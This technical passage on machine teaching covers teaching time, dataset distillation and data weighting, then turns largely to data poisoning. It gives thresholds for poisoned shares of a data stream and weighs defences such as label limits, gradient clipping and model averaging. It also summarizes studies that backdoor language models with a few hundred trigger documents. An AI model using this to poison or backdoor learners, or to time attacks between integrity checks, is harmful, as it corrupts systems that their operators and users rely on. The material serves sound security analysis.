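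The teacher in these experiments treats the dataset's labels as the target function because it has no finished network for the learner to copy. The rule therefore amounts to training on the examples with the largest errors. A mislabeled example can keep a large error and be selected repeatedly, and the attention paper leaves robustness to such noise for future work. Its teacher did better when it sampled examples at random, favoring large errors, than when it always took the largest ones. On one schedule, sampling raised the image recognition score from 91.4% to 92.3% and the score for dividing an image into labeled regions from 48.4 to 52.6.

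### Choosing labels for a network

The label formula for the least-squares learner also has a version for networks. If the learner predicts p at x and the target predicts p*, the teacher writes

y = p + (p* − p)/(ηΘ),

where Θ is the squared length of the output's gradient at x, which takes the place of ‖x‖². In a linear learner, the teacher can compute that number from the input alone. In a network it depends on the current parameters, so a teacher who sees only predictions has to estimate it, for example by presenting an example and measuring how much the prediction changes.

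The formula is exact for a linear learner but only approximate for a network, and the extreme labels it produces make the approximation poor. The two-parameter network at (0.316, 0.316) predicts 0.1 for x = 1, and the target is 0.5. With η = 0.01, Θ is 0.2 and the formula gives a label of 200.1. The update then triples both parameters, and the prediction jumps to 0.9. A label of about 123.7 would bring the prediction to 0.5, but the teacher can find it only by calculating the complete update.

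Smaller labels avoid the overshoot but take more steps. If the label may differ from the prediction by at most 10, each example with x = 1 multiplies both parameters by at most 1.1, and the network needs nine examples.

The label also gives the teacher little control over the direction of the step. For the image network with ten outputs, the teacher can choose ten label values for a given image, so the 79,510 parameters can move in at most ten independent directions.

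### Distilled training sets

Dataset distillation, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples that train a network to perform nearly as well. When the network's starting parameters are known and the examples come in a fixed order, this is sequential teaching in which the teacher can construct any input and the goal is any final network that does well on real data, rather than specific target parameters.

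To improve a synthetic sequence of T examples, the teacher simulates training from w_0 to w_T and measures the loss J of the final network on real data. It then works backward. Let p_T be the gradient of J at w_T, and for each earlier step let

p_t = p_{t+1} − ηH_t p_{t+1},

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example t at the parameters w_t. The vector p_t gives the change in the final loss per small change in w_t. It is a co-state, and for the least-squares learner the recursion is the discrete form of the co-state equation under gradient flow. With g_t as the gradient on example t, the teacher can change the pixels of that example in whichever direction increases g_t·p_{t+1}, then simulate again.

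This search minimizes the final loss for a sequence length that the teacher fixes in advance. Like the NLP program, it is local, so it can't rule out that a shorter sequence would be enough.

A teaching sequence works best for the starting point it was built for. If a least-squares learner's starting point is unknown, the teacher must in effect use one sequence for a whole class of learners, and each example can erase the differences between them along only one direction. If inputs may be as long as 1/√η, a sequence that brings every possible start exactly to the target therefore needs as many examples as there are parameters. A learner with 784 parameters would need 784 examples, whereas one is enough from a known start.

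An approximate goal is easier to reach. If the 784 starting values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, a single example designed for the average start leaves a typical learner up to about 0.28 from the target, depending on the length of the input. Many errors in a network's parameters also hardly affect its predictions, and if two starts differ only in the order of their hidden units, the same sequence works equally well for both. The reason for the loss still applies to networks, although the count of 784 doesn't carry over directly.

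Some methods avoid the problem by removing the training path. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) describes a line of work that optimizes synthetic examples for kernel ridge regression, using a kernel inspired by infinitely wide networks. This regression has a closed-form solution that doesn't depend on a starting point or the order of the examples. The synthetic set is therefore easier to compute, but the task becomes batch teaching again, which doesn't count gradient steps.

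### Weighting the data for a language model

Developers of language models normally can't write the training text from scratch, but they can choose which documents to use from a large collection. In 2024, Gu and colleagues applied Pontryagin's conditions to this choice, giving each document a weight that stays constant throughout training.

The calculation can use the same backward recursion as distillation. Let γ_n be the weight of document n, with all weights nonnegative and adding up to 1. At each step, the model moves against the weighted average of the documents' gradients:

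w_{t+1} = w_t − η(γ₁g₁ + γ₂g₂ + …).

Suppose the goal is to minimize the sum, over all steps, of the loss J on the tasks the developer cares about. This rewards a model for improving early as well as for ending well. The co-state recursion then gains the gradient of J at each step:

p_t = ∇J(w_t) + p_{t+1} − ηH_t p_{t+1},

where H_t now belongs to the weighted loss. The score of document n is the sum over all steps of g_n·p_{t+1}. Raising its weight slightly lowers the total loss in proportion to this score. At the best weights, every document that the model uses must therefore have the same score, and no unused document can have a higher one. This is a necessary condition, so weights that meet it may still not be the best.

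Computing the scores exactly is impractical for a large model. The scores depend on the whole training path, which depends on the document weights, so the developer would have to train, score, change the weights and train again. Saving the path of a model with 7 billion parameters over 10,000 steps would also mean storing 70 trillion numbers. A more practical method is to compute scores for a small model on a sample of the documents, then train a faster program to predict the scores of the rest. This assumes that the same documents help a larger model.

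Another shortcut is to drop the term with H_t. The co-state is then the sum of the later gradients of J, and a document scores highly if its own gradient points in the same direction. Each approximation reduces the computation but weakens the case that the selection is optimal. The selection is therefore a heuristic and should be judged by training models on it.

Even an exact solution would be weaker than step-by-step teaching, because constant weights can't change as the learner progresses. Suppose a learner's only parameter starts at 0, its target is 1, and η = 0.01. The pool contains two examples with input 1, one labeled 5 and one labeled 1. A teacher who chooses at each step can present the example labeled 5 22 times, which brings the parameter to 0.992, then switch to the example labeled 1, which keeps it near 1.

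With constant weights, the learner instead heads toward 1 + 4γ, where γ is the weight of the first example. A large γ gets it to the target quickly but then makes it overshoot. If training lasts 300 steps and the parameter has to reach and stay within 0.01 of the target, the best constant weights get it there at step 268. That is faster than the 459 steps needed with only the truthful example, but it is about 12 times as many steps as the teacher who can switch needs.

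Timing also seems to matter in practice for signal networks. The teacher that presented a growing share of the pixels and reselected them less and less often took 211 seconds and reached an image quality of 37.0 decibels. The teacher that did roughly the reverse took 225 seconds and reached only 33.6 decibels, lower than the 36.0 of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to such networks learning smooth regions before fine detail, so that the second teacher wastes many of the pixels it presents early and presents too few later.

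## What minimum teaching time says about a data poisoner

Some systems keep learning after their release, for example from emails that users mark as spam. The minimum teaching time T is the smallest number of incoming examples that could bring such a system to a harmful model if a poisoner knew the learner exactly and wrote every example. A weaker poisoner needs at least T steps, as long as the clean examples obey the same limits as the poisoner's, because the stronger poisoner could have chosen the same sequence of examples.

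### A step count is not a guarantee

The number of examples a heuristic takes to reach the harmful model is an upper bound on the length of the shortest attack. On the largest move in Lessard and colleagues' corrected comparison, from norm 16 to norm 8, GREEDY takes 10,581 examples and the solver takes 346. An operator who tested only with GREEDY might decide that comparing the model with a trusted copy every 5,000 examples is frequent enough, but the solver's attack could finish between two checks.

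The 346 is also an upper bound, because the solver searches locally. A lower bound has to hold for every possible sequence. At η = 0.01 and with unit limits, one example moves the learner by at most 0.01 × (‖w‖ + 1), so it can shrink ‖w‖ + 1 by at most 1%. Reducing ‖w‖ + 1 from 17 to 9 therefore takes at least 64 examples. For this target, checking every 60 examples is frequent enough and checking every 350 is not, but the bounds don't settle whether intervals between 64 and 346 are short enough.

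The norm-growth bound does better on moves away from the origin, where it can come within a few examples of the minimum.

The rest of the calculations here use one small task, in which the learner has 20 parameters and η = 0.01. Its clean examples have label 0 and inputs of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, so the clean learner is at the origin. The harmful target is a model of norm 1 in some direction, and both limits equal 1. The norm-growth bound gives a minimum of 199 examples. A poisoner who writes every example can finish in 219, using 69 to reach norm 1/2 and 150 for the rest. These counts, and those in the tables on partial control and defences below, follow from the update rule and are not published results.

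### What the number assumes

The 219 rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoner knows the starting model | The plan misses, or the poisoner spends queries on finding the model | If the start is off by 0.1 at right angles to the target, the learner ends 0.1 from the target |
| It knows the step size | The plan overshoots or stops short | If η is 0.008 instead of 0.01, the learner ends at norm 0.88 |
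| It writes every example | The attack takes longer, perhaps forever | With half the stream, it takes about 485 examples |
| Nobody filters the data | Fewer examples are admissible | If a filter rejects labels larger than 0.5, it takes 819 examples |
| It must reach the exact target | A looser goal takes fewer examples | If norm 1/2 does enough harm, 69 examples suffice |

A poisoner who lacks any of the first four needs at least as many examples as before, so a lower bound calculated with them still holds. But a bound calculated for one exact set of parameters can badly overstate a system's safety if the attacker would accept others. Moving the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0) takes 151 examples, but a poisoner who only wants the input (0.6, −0.8) to get a positive score needs no more than 59. An assessor should therefore describe the whole set of unacceptable models and calculate a lower bound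 on the time needed to reach any of them.

T also counts updates rather than submitted examples, so if the system replays every example ten times, a poisoner could get 219 updates from about 22 examples.

### A poisoner with a share of the stream

Most poisoners can't write every example, so suppose a fraction α of the stream comes from the poisoner and the rest is clean. When the learning rate η is small, many clean examples arrive before the model changes much, so their average effect closely approximates their individual effects.

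Under gradient flow, a poisoned example adds at most 1/2 to the squared norm per unit of time. A clean example with label 0 removes 2(w·x)², which averages 2‖w‖²/20 over all directions. The squared norm therefore grows at a rate of at most

α/2 − (1 − α)‖w‖²/10.

At norm 1, the poisoner's push balances the clean data's pull when α/2 = (1 − α)/10, which gives α = 1/6. With a smaller share, the clean data pulls the learner back faster than the poisoner can push it out, and the minimum time is infinite.

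| Poisoned share | Stream examples to reach norm 1 | Poisoned examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 219 | 219 |
| 50% | about 485 | about 243 |
| 25% | about 1,300 | about 326 |
| 20% | about 2,110 | about 423 |
| 17% | about 4,640 | about 789 |
| 1/6 or less | never | |

Teaching time rises steeply only near the threshold. At a 25% share, the poisoner needs about 1.5 times as many examples of its own as it would with full control.

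The share of the stream a poisoner needs depends on the target model as well as the system. A poisoner with 10% of the stream can hold the learner at norm 0.75, and one with 1% can hold it at norm 0.17. If a model of norm 0.15 is harmful, a 1% share is enough.

The threshold is also less sharp if the poisoned examples arrive at random times, because the norm then fluctuates by about 0.03 around its average at this step size. A poisoner with 15.5% of the stream would hold the norm at about 0.96 on average and would eventually reach 1 by chance, while one with 10% practically never would.

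The calculation assumes the poison is spread evenly, but a poisoner who controls 1% of a stream of 22,000 examples can reach norm 1 by placing all 220 poisoned examples in a row at the end. A limit on any one source's share therefore protects the learner only if the operator enforces it over short windows. If the poison then stops, the norm halves after about 1,390 clean examples, so a poisoner who wants a lasting effect has to keep contributing.

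The clean data's coverage of the target direction also moves the threshold. Let λ be the average of (x·u)² over clean inputs, where u is the unit vector toward the target. The share that holds the learner at norm r, for r of at least 1/2, is

α = 4λr²/(4λr² + 1).

With inputs spread evenly over 20 dimensions, λ is 1/20 and the share is 1/6. With 1,000 dimensions, the share is 0.4%. If no clean input has any component in the target direction, λ is zero and any share works. Clean data then never undoes the damage, so the poisoner needs 219 examples whether the stream contains a thousand clean examples or a billion.

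A real poisoner does not know which clean examples will come next. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss from not knowing this, measured by total cost instead of time, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after the attacker has observed n clean examples. But the constants are large. For a stream that draws on 1,000 distinct items, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, their bound falls below the largest possible total cost only after about 14 million observations. A defender can't rely on this, because replanning at every step did almost as well as knowing the whole stream in their two-cluster experiment.

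### Thresholds from other settings

The same share of one sixth appears when the learner trains on a fixed dataset until it converges. A poisoner can then produce a target model only if its examples can cancel the average gradient of the clean data at the target, since otherwise training would move the model away. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives a formula from this condition. For a linear model, the formula compares the clean gradient's component along w* with the most negative value that (w*·x)β can take on a single admissible example, where β is the derivative of the loss. In the task above these are 0.05 and −0.25, so the threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 1/6. The two settings give the same share because a slowly learning model comes to rest where the average gradient of its stream is zero.

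Without limits on inputs and labels, the formula gives a threshold of zero for least squares. Lu and colleagues stress that logistic regression, by contrast, has a positive threshold for some targets even when inputs may be arbitrarily long. Under logistic loss, a poisoned example's gradient times its prediction can't fall below about −0.28, so the poisoner has to make up for each example's limited effect by adding more of them.

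Their experiments show that an exact-target threshold can be a poor measure of harm. They chose damaging parameters for several image classifiers, calculated the threshold for each, and retrained from scratch on clean and poisoned data together. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points and the amount of poison as a ratio to the clean data. A ratio of 1 means that half of all the data is poisoned.

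| Classifier and data | Threshold ratio | Loss from overwriting the parameters | Loss at ratio 0.03 | Loss at ratio 0.1 | Loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

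For logistic regression, reaching the target takes more poisoned data than clean data, but a tenth as much poisoned data as clean data causes 90% of the damage. For neural networks, the threshold is only a necessary condition, so a ratio of poisoned to clean data above it does not guarantee success.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples that does not require a formula for the gradient. If another model has a lower total loss on the clean data than the target, a learner that minimizes total loss will not choose the target until the poisoned examples make up the difference. Dividing this difference by the most that one example can reduce it gives a lower bound, apart from a correction for regularization, and every such model gives a valid bound.

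They compare this bound with the number of examples their own attack used. Much like the surrogate teacher described earlier, the attack repeatedly adds the example on which the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's, then retrains the current model.

| Support vector machine and goal | Examples the attack used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, misclassify one group | 1,866 | 1,667 |
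| Digits 1 and 7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| Dogs and fish, 10% error | 32 | 15 |

The minimum number of poisoning examples is known to within 12% on the income data, but only to within a factor of two on the digits at 5% error. The bounds apply to the models that the attack produced, so another model that does the same harm might take fewer examples. Suya and colleagues give no bound for logistic regression because they could not be sure of finding the most that one example can contribute. Underestimating that amount would make the lower bound too high, and therefore wrong.

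Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti found a different kind of threshold in *Attacks on Online Learners*. Their attacker replaces each true label with a mixture of that label and the one a harmful target model would give, subject to a penalty on the size of the change, weighted by C. When batches are large, the learner settles a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the true model to the target. If the target reverses every prediction, accuracy falls from 100% to zero as C drops below 1. The parameters change smoothly through this point, from 48% of the way to the target at C = 1.1 to 53% at C = 0.9, so an operator who watches only accuracy would see no change until the collapse.

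For an attacker who controls only a fraction ρ of each large batch, the effective penalty is C/ρ, so with a tenth of the labels the collapse comes at C = 0.1. This threshold on C never rules out an attack with a small share of the labels, because only the penalty limits how far the attacker can exaggerate them. If every label had to lie between the true one and the target's, the learner could move at most a fraction ρ of the way to the target, and reversing its predictions would take more than half of the labels. The poisoner in the task above needs only a sixth because it also chooses the inputs and points them all in one direction.

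### What defences do to the teaching time

A defence that raises T is worth having only if it slows the poisoner more than it slows honest learning. The next table compares five settings on the same task. For honest learning, it gives the number of random inputs with truthful labels that a learner starting at the origin needs to cut its distance from a true model of norm 1 to 1% of the starting distance.

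| Defence | T with full control | Share needed to hold norm 1 | Honest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 17% | about 9,250 examples |
| η = 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 2,193 | 17% | about 92,100 examples |
| Every input shortened to length 0.5 | 277 | 5% | about 36,900 examples |
| Labels limited to 0.5 | 819 | 44% | ends 1.5% short of the true model |
| Labels limited to 0.25 | 3,219 | 76% | ends 25% short of the true model |
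| Gradients clipped to length 0.1 | 1,000 | 15% | about 11,300 examples |

Smaller steps slow the attack and honest learning equally. They leave more time to notice the attack and make honest learning less sensitive to noisy labels, but they don't change the share of the data that the poisoner needs.

Shortening the inputs helps the poisoner. The pull of clean data falls with the square of the input's length, here to a quarter of what it was, while the poisoner can push just as hard at norm 1 as before. The poisoner now needs a share of only 5% to do what took 17% before. This problem arises when a limit affects honest data, not when it removes only inputs longer than any honest one.

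Label limits work best in this task because the poisoner's push depends on the square of R_y. But a limit that cuts off honest labels biases the learner. For a true model of norm 1 in 20 dimensions, about 2% of honest labels exceed 0.5 in magnitude, and about 27% exceed 0.25. An operator could use trusted past data to set the limit at a level that honest labels seldom reach.

Gradient clipping shortens any update whose gradient is longer than a chosen length c. Here it more than quadruples T, while honest learning needs about 22% more examples, mostly at the beginning, when honest errors are large. The share of the data the poisoner needs falls slightly because clipping also weakens the clean data's effect on the learner.

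Clipping also gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on the learner being linear. If no update can be longer than ηc, then

T ≥ ‖w* − w_0‖/(ηc)

for any model trained by plain gradient steps, including a neural network. The difficulty moves to the distance, because nobody knows how far the nearest harmful setting of a large network lies from its current parameters. Optimisers that rescale gradients after clipping need their own limit on the length of a step.

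A learner whose step size shrinks over time is easier to poison early in training than late. In the task above, the poisoner needs 2.19 units of gradient-flow time. If the step size after t examples is 0.5/t, the time available between example t₁ and example t₂ is 0.5 log(t₂/t₁), so t₂ has to be about 80 times t₁. A poisoner who starts at example 10 finishes at about example 800, while one who starts at example 1,000 finishes at about 80,000. The smaller steps weaken honest corrections that arrive late just as much.

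Experiments on real data show the same vulnerability at the start of the stream. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) gave an attacker full knowledge of a stream of 400 examples and let it alter a limited number. The learner forced every input coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. When the step size shrank quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the attacks concentrated on the beginning of the stream and did more damage than under a constant or slowly shrinking step size. Under the other two schedules, an attacker targeting only the final model mostly altered the last examples.

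Wang and Chaudhuri suggest, but did not test, using the average of many recent models so that no classifier depends heavily on a few examples. In the task above, averaging would weaken an attack at the end of the stream. If the last 219 examples in a stream of 22,000 are poisoned and the system uses the average model over the last 11,000 steps, that average has a norm of only about 0.012 instead of 1. But an averaged model reacts slowly to genuine changes in the data, and a poisoner with a steady share of the stream gains as much influence over the average as over the model itself.

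Filters help less when poisoned inputs are also limited to the range of the clean ones, because poison within that range is harder to pick out. Lu and colleagues tested Sever, a defence that removes the examples with the most unusual gradients, on logistic regression with 3% as much poison as clean data. Without limits on the poisoned inputs, Sever reduced the loss of accuracy from 22.8 points to 12.8. With the limits, it reduced the loss from 11.3 points to 9.7.

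### Poison counts for language models

Research on poisoning language models usually measures an attack by its number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

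The two attackers have different goals, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the threshold of one sixth. The poisoner in the least-squares task has to overcome clean data that covers every direction, including the one the poisoner wants to change. A trigger phrase that never occurs in clean text is closer to the case where λ is zero, in which the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. This is an analogy with a 20-parameter linear model, and it doesn't establish why large networks behave as they do. The analogy is also imperfect, because clean data has some effect on such behavior. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened.

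Souly and colleagues also found that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them shared a batch. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and putting the poisoned examples into fewer batches gives it fewer such steps. If so, the number of updates, which teaching time counts, matters more than the number of documents. They leave this question to further work.

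Later work complicates the idea that a poisoner needs a constant number of examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments that taught models to answer Michael in German. At a batch size of 128, the effect needed about 500 poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behavior from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples predicted the result alone. With the training set size fixed, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew, so diluting the poison could strengthen it. Too much clean data weakened the effect once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, that happens when the training set exceeds 64,000 examples.

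*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity also changes during training. Its experiments used language models of four sizes, trained on data poisoned with gibberish or language switching. The slope and intercept of the fitted relation between poisoning and its effect changed between checkpoints and differed with model size. A count measured at the end of one training run may therefore not apply to another model size or stage of training.

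None of these numbers is a minimum teaching time. Souly and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in advance, without adjusting them to the model's state, so a poisoner who could observe the model and choose each document accordingly might need fewer. The attack failed with 100 documents written in one way, but 100 documents written differently might have succeeded.

The attack also aims at a behavior, which countless parameter settings would produce. Steering the model to one particular setting would take far more data. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If each token comes from a vocabulary of about 200,000, the documents carry roughly 7 million bits of information, while a list of 13 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 208 billion bits. With the rest of training fixed, a poisoner would need at least about 7 million documents of this length to be able to pick out an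 arbitrary setting. For a large network, the teaching time to exact parameters can be enormous while the time to a harmful behavior is short, so a security assessment has to be based on the shorter time.
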